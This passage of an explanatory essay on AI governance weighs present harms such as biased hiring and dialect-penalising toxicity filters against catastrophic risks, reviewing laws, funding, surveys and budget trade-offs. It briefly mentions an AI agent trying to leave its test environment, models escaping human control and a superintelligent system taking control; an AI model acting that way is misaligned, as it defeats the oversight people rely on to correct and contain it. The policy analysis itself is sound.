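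Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with the views of 272 experts. The experts rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 documents mentioned it, compared with 415 for national security. The archive leaves out general laws that do not mention AI, and finance has many of those, so the low count need not mean that banks escape regulation. It also leaves out much of the law on discrimination, privacy and fraud, so laws probably cover social harms more than the table suggests.

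### Does enacted law favour extreme risks?

The table below compares what each rule or body singles out.

| Rule or body | Harms it singles out | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans | Nine practices, mostly harmful to rights and dignity | Binding |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Unfair or unsafe decisions in areas such as hiring, credit and education | Postponed to 2027 or 2028 |
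| EU duties for the most capable models | Systemic risks, with four that every signatory of the Code must assess | Binding, though signing the Code is voluntary |
| NIST's profile | 12 risks, most of them social | Voluntary |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Mass casualties or losses above $1 billion in one incident | Binding |
| US access before release | Not public | Officially voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and serious crime | No power to compel companies when renamed |

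The 2024 claim fits the first AI summit, which Britain held in 2023, fairly well, but later ones less so. The declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025 dealt largely with jobs, energy use and access to AI, and Britain and the United States declined to sign it.

The claim that law favours extreme risks is true of rules for developers of the most advanced models, but not of enacted law in general. Three of the four risks that the EU's Code requires these developers to address are extreme, and Senate Bill 53 covers only extreme risks. Many more rules apply to the companies and people who use AI, and these mainly address social harms. They include the EU's bans and American laws on sexual images, chatbots and hiring.

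Part of this division is justified, because new rules for developers were most needed where older law offered little protection. An applicant rejected by an employer because of her race can rely on discrimination law that is decades older than ChatGPT, but no older law required a developer to check whether its model could escape human control.

The division still leaves a gap, because some social harms begin inside the model. Bone and colleagues traced age bias in one family of models to supervised fine-tuning, a stage that the developer controls. Discrimination law puts pressure mainly on the employer, who cannot retrain the model, while the Code lets the developer decide that the problem is not systemic. Adding discrimination to the risks that every signatory must assess would close much of this gap in Europe. This would add little work for developers, who can already run thousands of tests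 for discrimination.

Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws and frameworks on their coverage of 29 risks. A score of 0 meant that a document did not address the risk, and 3 meant that it contained both measures and a way to enforce them. The average score was 0.64. Franklin found economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed, which supports the 2024 paper's claim that they are neglected. Franklin also found hardly any enforcement mechanisms, so even the extreme risks that receive attention have little protection against them. One person assigned these scores, and a different choice of documents could change the results.

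Both kinds of rule largely leave out some harms. The EU's Code mentions environmental damage and the concentration of power only as examples to consider, and California's Senate Bill 53 does not cover them. Only two of the 684 federal documents describe detailed measures against environmental harm. Neither the Code's four compulsory risks nor the bill's definition of catastrophe covers the pay or working conditions of the people who label a model's training data.

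## Does concern about catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Gaps in the law do not show why lawmakers left them. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues blamed the visibility gap on talk of extinction, which they thought had drawn attention away from harms people already suffer. This "distraction argument" is right only if hearing less about catastrophe would lead governments, researchers and the public to do more about present harms.

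A drop in the share of attention given to present harms does not prove that concern about catastrophe draws attention away from them. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on biased hiring tools, then adds $30 million for work on biological weapons. The share for hiring tools falls from 100% to 25%, but that work still gets $10 million. The new work would draw money away from it only if the foundation cut the $10 million or dropped a plan to increase it.

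The argument combines four claims:

- **Public concern:** people who hear about catastrophe worry less about bias, fraud or job losses.
- **Research:** scientists study catastrophe when they would otherwise have studied present harms.
- **Funding:** donors and governments move money from present harms to catastrophe.
- **Political agendas:** officials spend time and write rules on catastrophe at the expense of present harms.

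Evidence for one claim does not settle the others. For example, voters could stay just as worried about bias while a ministry assigns all its AI staff to the risk of biological weapons.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants included 3,000 Americans in the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style constant.

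Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the headlines' estimated effect on those ratings.

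| Rating of present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six ratings fell, by 0.42. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. After the same correction, the only clear effect in the table is the rise of 0.18. Participants also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

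These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias, but they cannot show what months of news coverage would do. On a rating scale, someone can also give both bias and extinction 9 out of 10, even if they have time to campaign about only one. The researchers did ask participants to rank the risks and to say whether they would sign a petition, which would be better tests of priorities, but the research article reports only the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is a more cautious claim than the research article's title.

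### Separate research communities

The claim about research is harder to test, because nobody can count the papers that researchers would otherwise have written. Two teams have measured how separate the fields of AI safety and AI ethics are, which is easier.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

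They then linked researchers who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. If people chose co-authors at random from two groups of similar size, the figure would be about 50%.

However, that figure may leave out many of the people who connect the two fields. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 2,328 had a mixture of safety and ethics keywords. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were within their own field. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, these percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, were within a field. This calculation includes only two groups, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left out the mixed authors or assigned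 each of them to one field.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics communities. But when the researchers shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the whole network, in which a few people have very many co-authors.

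Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied what papers contain instead of who wrote them. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score each paper from 1 to 4 on "engagement", how seriously it discusses the other field's positions, and "integration", how far it combines the two fields' ideas. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low, and the two scores together place each paper in one of four modes.

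| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What it means | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Works within one field and does not discuss the other's arguments | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Includes both fields' concerns but avoids their disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Faces the disagreements and looks for joint work | 59 |
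| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Tries to discredit the other field | 32 |

The total is 19 short of 3,555 because the researchers could not get the full text of every paper.

To check the model, the researchers scored 272 papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. At first, kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores when the reasons convinced them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures are therefore not an independent check, and the counts for the three rare modes are approximate.

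The label "disengagement" also suggests more hostility than the scores can show. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper about a robot's faulty sensor would get the same low scores because AI ethics is irrelevant to its subject. Most of the 95.4% is probably ordinary specialisation. Open attacks are rare, although they are more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%). Some of those ethics papers argue that the focus on future threats obscures harms that AI systems already cause.

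Two research communities can work separately without competing. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from both communities and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines and placed less value on studies with human participants. Researchers also lacked the time, money and access to participants that such studies need. Most of the sample came through a conference meant for both communities, so researchers elsewhere may be even less inclined to collaborate. Differences in training and resources could keep the communities apart even if neither took anything away from the other.

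Neither team tracked researchers, university posts or grants over several years to check whether safety grew at the expense of ethics, which would be necessary to show that the two fields compete.

### Funding

Spending on AI safety is growing fast. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to AI safety, security and the growth of the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and forecasts more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected grants for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion. Many of its figures are estimates, and the total counts some money twice because funders give to one another.

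The sums for present harms look much smaller. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford and Mozilla, has promised $500 million over five years, or an average of $100 million a year, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The pledge covers democracy, education, culture, work and security. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the coalition's shared fund has awarded $8 million to its first 12 grantees and set aside $10 million for an open call. In Europe, 18 funders have pledged €10 million, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

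These totals are not directly comparable. The safety figures include expensive computing for technical research, while the Humanity AI figure leaves out what universities, companies and governments spend on privacy or fairness. Nobody appears to have published a total for both sides that counts the same kinds of spending.

Even if the gap really were ten to one, it would not show that donors had moved money from one cause to the other. None of the ten foundations that started Humanity AI is among Manifund's 13 safety funders. In November 2023, when talk of extinction was at its height, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. Coefficient Giving is increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare, so its AI budget does not seem to come out of a fixed total.

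Competition for staff is more plausible. Coefficient Giving says that its main constraint is a shortage of staff time, and it encourages the groups it funds to raise salaries to attract talent. A statistician who could test hiring tools for age bias might take a better-paid job testing models for dangerous abilities, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

Government budgets do not settle the question either. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. The institute's Alignment Project, which companies and charities also fund, has over £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. But there appears to be no public breakdown of such an institute's spending by type of harm, so we cannot tell whether spending on one type has grown at the expense of another.

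### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from interviews and articles by people who make it, including a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
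2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect in the first premise exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. AI executives have a lot of influence over policy, but so did tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down the dangers of their products.

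The researchers found little evidence that companies consistently steer debate towards future risks. As a counterexample, they cite Google's chief executive, who in 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from Gemini "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. The example is weak because a company can apologise for an embarrassing product and still talk mainly about future risks when it meets ministers.

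Their evidence about politicians is stronger. President Biden's 2023 order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous models. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

The evidence from summit programmes is more mixed. At Britain's 2023 summit, three of the four round tables on risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one was about effects on society. The organisers said that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable, but it helps the people harmed by these problems only if those other bodies address them. The 2025 Paris summit did not repeat the imbalance between the round tables.

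The second premise depends on attention being limited. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* defends the premise by arguing that people and institutions can attend to only so much, and that they copy one another's choice of subject. But concern about catastrophe could take attention from subjects unrelated to AI. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about football, and readers who become interested in AI may want to know about biased hiring too.

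Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported but concede that some distraction is possible. A developer with limited time might have to choose between removing biased text from its training data and working on a measure against loss of control, and removing the text might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's examples carefully, but it doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

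### Influence that does not depend on public opinion

Critics can accept the survey results and still believe the distraction argument, because companies can shape policy without changing what the public thinks. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American in 2023 that corporate AI laboratories use poor research to draw regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

Suppose a ministry has 20 officials working on AI. They ask the leading developers for advice, since those companies know the models best. The developers describe dangers that only future models could cause, and the ministry writes tests for those dangers and hires specialists to run them. Voters may have been worried about hiring tools all along, but when rejected job applicants complain about one, none of the 20 officials has the time or training to investigate.

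This is the strongest form of the argument, and two facts fit it. The EU's Code is stricter about loss of control than about discrimination, and the British institute's remit no longer includes bias. But neither fact shows that companies were responsible, and the institute's new work on fraud and child abuse suggests a preference for work on crime and security rather than distant catastrophes.

Companies' behaviour only partly fits the theory. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. This supports the suspicion that a company may warn about the future while resisting rules on its current products. But OpenAI lobbied months before extinction became a major political topic, so it did not need that topic to resist regulation. OpenAI and Meta also opposed the California bill on catastrophic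 risk that Newsom vetoed. If talk of catastrophe were only a way to avoid regulation, these companies should have been less worried when legislators acted on it.

Researchers could test the theory by comparing successive drafts of a law with companies' written submissions and meetings, to see which harms lawmakers dropped and who had asked them to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left lobbying and private funding out of their analysis, although they think these may be the main causes of open hostility between the fields. Funding for work on present harms deserves the same scrutiny. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, has given $50 million to community organisations and other non-profits and promised another $50 million in 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Groups that depend on this money may find it harder to criticise OpenAI.

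### Does attention to present harms delay preparation for catastrophe?

Some people who worry about extinction make the opposite accusation, that the time legislators spend on present harms such as bias takes time away from preventing extinction. One online post, *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, includes the reply that societies already have laws for current harms but few for threats of extinction.

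In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) gives a more careful reason for concern. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

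Price applies this to the Nature editorial, which urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" because AI already poses risks. If the editors were wrong to dismiss the danger, the harm could be enormous, so he thinks they needed much stronger evidence than they had. This is a good objection to dismissing catastrophe, but it does not show that work on present harms has delayed anything, and Price does not claim that it does. He wants the same institutions to handle both kinds of risk, partly because today's decisions about AI limit what people can do later.

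Newsom's veto is probably the best evidence for the reverse claim, that concern about other harms draws attention away from catastrophe. He objected that the bill on catastrophic risk concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive, so concern about other harms helped to justify rejecting a law against extreme ones. But he also said that the bill could burden California's AI companies and hold back innovation, and a year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which covers many of the same issues. If concern about other harms delayed legislation, the delay was short, and the industry's interests may have mattered more.

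No experimental evidence settles the matter. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group headlines about present harms, so they could have tested whether these made people less worried about catastrophe, but they report only the effects of the catastrophe headlines.

Economic and political priorities have sometimes set back both causes. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, calling it a barrier to American innovation. This ended the order's requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government, as well as its instructions to federal agencies on preventing discrimination by AI.

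## How can present harms and possible catastrophes be weighed together?

Even if concern about catastrophe does not make people forget present harms, governments and developers have to choose between measures. Their money and staff are limited, and a safeguard against one harm sometimes makes another worse. Filters against abusive text, for example, can reduce one present harm while worsening another.

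### Filters for toxic text and minority dialects

A developer that does not want its chatbot to insult people can delete abusive text from the training data. The makers of C4, a widely used dataset, deleted every web page that contained any word from a list of banned words. In 2021 Dodge and colleagues estimated that this removed 42% of the documents in African American English, but only 6% of those in the English more typical of white Americans.

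Steering a finished model away from abusive text can have a similar effect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tried four ways of doing this on GPT-2, an early language model. All four made its output less toxic. But one of them roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, and more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before detoxification, perplexity was already about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English. Another method, which had an adjustable strength, raised that ratio to almost 400 at a strong setting.

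Xu and colleagues blame the examples used to train toxicity filters. Labellers who do not know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so a filter can learn to treat the word "Muslim" itself as a sign of toxicity. These figures are for GPT-2, which is far weaker than current models, and do not describe today's chatbots, but a developer that trains a filter on badly labelled examples can still cause the same problem.

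Besides weakening the filter, a developer can have speakers of the dialect label the examples, although better labels cost more. It should also measure errors separately for each dialect. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 2% of harmless documents in standard English and 40% of those in African American English. If only one document in a thousand is in African American English, the overall error rate is still about 2%, and the developer will not notice the problem.

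### Should developers publish a model's weights?

Publishing a model's weights reduces lock-in and opacity, which the 2024 typology lists as one harm, but can increase misuse, which it lists as another. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patient records stay on site. A company can adapt the model to a neglected language and keep using it if the developer raises its prices or closes down. Researchers can also examine the weights, as Bone and colleagues did when they traced age bias to one training step.

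The harms fall largely on people who never chose to use the model, such as the women whose photos nudifier sites alter. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 that policymakers look at the marginal risk of an open model, meaning the harm it adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. This risk varies by misuse. An open model adds little to the danger of scam emails if fraudsters can already get well-written text elsewhere, but it adds much more to the danger of sexual deepfakes if companies don't let their closed models generate them.

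Open weights also spread power less widely than their supporters sometimes suggest. A start-up that downloads a model still depends on the few companies that can afford to train the next one, and it may have to rent their computers to run the one it has.

A developer that delays publishing a model's weights by six months loses six months of benefits, but it cannot undo the decision to publish a dangerous model. Before publishing, it should therefore test the model as someone determined to misuse it would. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. That version still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already released. This test was much more informative than checking whether the original model refused dangerous requests, though someone may later find a better way to train the model.

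For most models, the benefits of publishing the weights seem larger than the risks, because these models add little to existing dangers. If a model gave beginners real help with a biological weapon, the developer should keep the weights private and let vetted researchers study the model on the company's computers.

### Measures that help with both kinds of harm

Some measures do not require a trade-off between present harms and possible catastrophes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers in AI ethics and AI safety share concerns about transparency, reproducible results and weak governance. Incident reporting, independent audits and liability address these concerns.

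Aviation shows how incident reporting can help prevent rare disasters. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, with some protection from penalties. Investigators can therefore learn from near collisions without waiting for a crash. A similar system for AI could accept reports both of an agent that tried to leave its test environment and of a hiring tool that rejected every applicant over 60. California's Senate Bill 53 would require developers to report only incidents of the first kind, and only if they were serious enough.

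Independent auditors with access to a model could test it for age bias and for hacking ability. Testers such as METR currently need the company's permission. A legal right of access would help people who study either problem, although the tests would differ.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, gives a company a reason to prevent both biased rejections and large cyberattacks. It works poorly when nobody can trace a harm to one company, as with a gradual fall in wages, and when the harm is a very large disaster. If a company worth $50 billion caused $1 trillion in damage, its owners would lose at most $50 billion, so they would have too little reason to prevent the rest. Compulsory insurance would help because insurers would want to inspect the company's safeguards, but few insurers could cover $1 trillion.

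### Four ways to divide a budget

These measures do not remove the need to set priorities, since an auditor who spends a month examining hacking risks has less time to examine harms in hiring. In an invented example, a regulator has $10 million and two possible programmes that would each cost the full amount.

- The hiring programme would test hiring tools and make vendors correct them. It would prevent 4,000 wrongful rejections, each of which would cost an applicant $5,000 in lost pay. The total benefit is $20 million.
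- The DNA programme would check that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their customers. It would slightly reduce the chance that someone uses AI to start an epidemic that kills a million people.

One approach is to compare expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The risk management standard ISO 31000 recommends this, according to Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. To compare deaths with lost pay, the regulator must put a value on preventing a death, say $10 million, which is roughly what American agencies use. If the DNA programme lowers the chance of the epidemic by 4 in a million, its expected benefit is:

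(4 ÷ 1,000,000) × 1,000,000 deaths × $10 million = $40 million

That is twice the benefit of the hiring programme. But the benefit falls to $1 million if the reduction is only 1 in 10 million, and rises to $100 million if it is 1 in 100,000. The two programmes have equal benefits if the reduction is 2 in a million. Nobody has ever started an epidemic this way, so the regulator has no past cases to use in estimating the reduction.

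Averaging the estimates does not solve the problem. If the regulator considers all three equally likely, the average is 4.7 in a million and the DNA programme wins, mainly because of the highest estimate. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue, much as Price does, that even a very unlikely disaster can be worth preventing if it is bad enough. But the same arithmetic can justify almost anything. A programme that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a billion would be worth about $80 million, and nobody could check whether it had done so.

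The precautionary principle avoids the calculation. It holds that a lack of scientific certainty is not a good reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible harm. The regulator would fund the DNA programme if it found the route to an epidemic credible, even without an estimate of its probability. But it would still need a standard for what is credible, because people can imagine any number of disasters. Precautionary measures can also do harm, for example by delaying orders from vaccine researchers.

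A third approach gives priority to the worst-off, so a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. If most of the rejected applicants are poor, the regulator might count each dollar they gain as three. The hiring programme would then be worth $60 million, and the DNA programme would need a reduction of more than 6 in a million to beat it. The regulator would also have to decide who counts as worst-off, because the applicants may be among the poorest people today, but a person who dies in an epidemic loses far more than a job.

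The fourth approach treats rights as limits. If applicants have a right not to be denied a job because of their race, the regulator may not abandon them just because the money would do more good elsewhere. It might set aside $4 million to investigate every credible complaint, then allocate the rest by another rule. Rights also limit how the regulator can prevent an epidemic. For instance, it could not read everyone's private chatbot conversations to find the few people planning an attack.

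The table shows how the choice changes with the reduction in the chance of an epidemic.

| Approach | 1 in 10 million | 4 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Hiring | DNA | DNA |
| Precaution, if the route is credible | DNA | DNA | DNA |
| Priority for the worst-off, counting applicants' gains three times | Hiring | Hiring | DNA |
| Rights as limits | $4 million for hiring first | $4 million for hiring first | $4 million for hiring first |

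The regulator should probably split the money. The first million dollars spent on either programme is likely to do more good than the tenth, because staff can start with the worst hiring tools and the least careful DNA sellers. A split also limits the damage if the regulator's estimate of the probability is badly wrong.

### What 272 experts estimated

When nobody can measure a probability, one option is to ask experts. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, considered the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository. For each risk they knew well, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show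 how likely each level was over the next five years.

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in this scenario. Under "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Five risks stayed above 10% in this scenario. The table gives the chance of catastrophe for some of the risks.

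| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). Under the 2024 typology, three of these five risks would therefore count as social or biospheric rather than extreme.

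In this survey, "catastrophe" covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe civilisation-scale harm to things such as privacy or democracy. A costly series of cyberattacks could count even if nobody died, so a 10% chance of catastrophe is very different from a 10% chance of human extinction. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They also acknowledge that the different kinds of catastrophe may not be equally bad.

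The choice of experts may have raised the estimates. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and from other participants' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other participants came through a public form and professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. People who choose this work, and then volunteer for such a survey, may be more worried than other AI experts. About 79% of participants came from Europe or North America. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

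Saeri and colleagues also point out that their participants were not trained forecasters, who tend to give lower probabilities for extreme events. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but only for disasters that killed far more people, around 800 million in one case. The scoring may also help explain why every one of the 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, since people who have to divide points among five boxes often put some in each.

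MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary, notes that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That is a good reason for governments to investigate these risks more closely. But the regulator cannot use the survey to decide how to spend its $10 million, because the experts did not judge how well any particular measure works, and each may have imagined different "pragmatic" measures. The estimated chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks falls by nine percentage points between the scenarios, but that is the effect of an unspecified worldwide effort, not of one programme to check DNA sellers.

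### Can social harms build up into a catastrophe?

All four approaches to the budget treated biased hiring and mass death as separate problems. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions that separation. An existential risk is a possibility of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause such an outcome:

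- On the decisive view, one abrupt event does it, such as a superintelligent system taking control.
- On the accumulative view, many smaller harms weaken society over the years until it can no longer withstand a shock.

Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Hackers can enter homes through badly protected appliances, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Financial markets collapse and riots break out. People who no longer trust the news or their governments cannot organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

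The example shows how earlier harms could make a disaster worse. It doesn't fully support the claim that a "modest" disturbance could end civilisation, because blackouts across three continents would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen made a related argument in 2022, describing existing AI as a possible "risk factor", something that makes other existential dangers more likely or harder to handle. The standard example is a great-power war, which could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses Kasirzadeh's idea to argue that AI safety researchers should study falling wages and inequality. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns that harms from repeated everyday use can build up without any single event that clearly breaks a rule.

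One objection Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence of how fast a crisis can spread, but it does little to show that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years.

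The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies watching different parts of society and sharing what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for signs of a banking crisis. That would be useful, but the bodies would need to know what level of distrust or unemployment is dangerous, and she leaves those thresholds to later research.

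*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes people slowly losing influence as AI takes over their roles in the economy, culture and government. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both this account and Kasirzadeh's scenario include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, as if people would watch their society fall apart without organising against it. The November 2026 votes against data centres give him some support, since people organised long before conditions were anything like those Kasirzadeh describes for 2040.

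The criticism is slightly too strong, because Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries. Resistance may not make the future safer. Jedlička himself expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

The accumulative view gives the regulator another reason to fund the hiring programme, but not a better estimate of its value. Suppose that less discrimination would also strengthen trust in institutions, and so reduce by 1 in a million the chance of a collapse that kills a million people. The programme's value would rise from $20 million to $30 million. That probability is even harder to measure than the one for the DNA programme, because many more steps lie between a rejected applicant and a collapse. The 4,000 applicants deserve protection whether or not their rejections could contribute to a collapse.

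### Resilience as a response to both

Resilience, a society's ability to withstand a shock and recover from it, offers a way to act without first deciding which danger is more likely. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and say that it must become central. Their November 2026 essay also announced STABL, a non-profit organisation to research the subject.

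Kapoor and colleagues describe their position using a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change. Many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Some of the industry's strongest critics share that expectation, so they concentrate on slowing the technology down. Another group takes only the obstacles seriously and tries to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will determine how soon it transforms society.

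The three researchers use medicine as an example. Some people predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, while others answer that clinical trials will still take years. The researchers agree that trials are an obstacle, but think the second group should also ask how to make them faster while keeping them safe.

They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look beyond aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. A safeguard inside one company's model does not prevent misuse of another company's open-weight model. But a hospital that can work without its computers is better protected against an attack using any model, and against outages caused by storms or faulty updates. Suppose the regulator could spend its $10 million on such preparations and prevent three deaths from ordinary failures. At $10 million for each death prevented,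 this would be worth $30 million, more than the hiring programme, even if no AI-assisted attack occurred.

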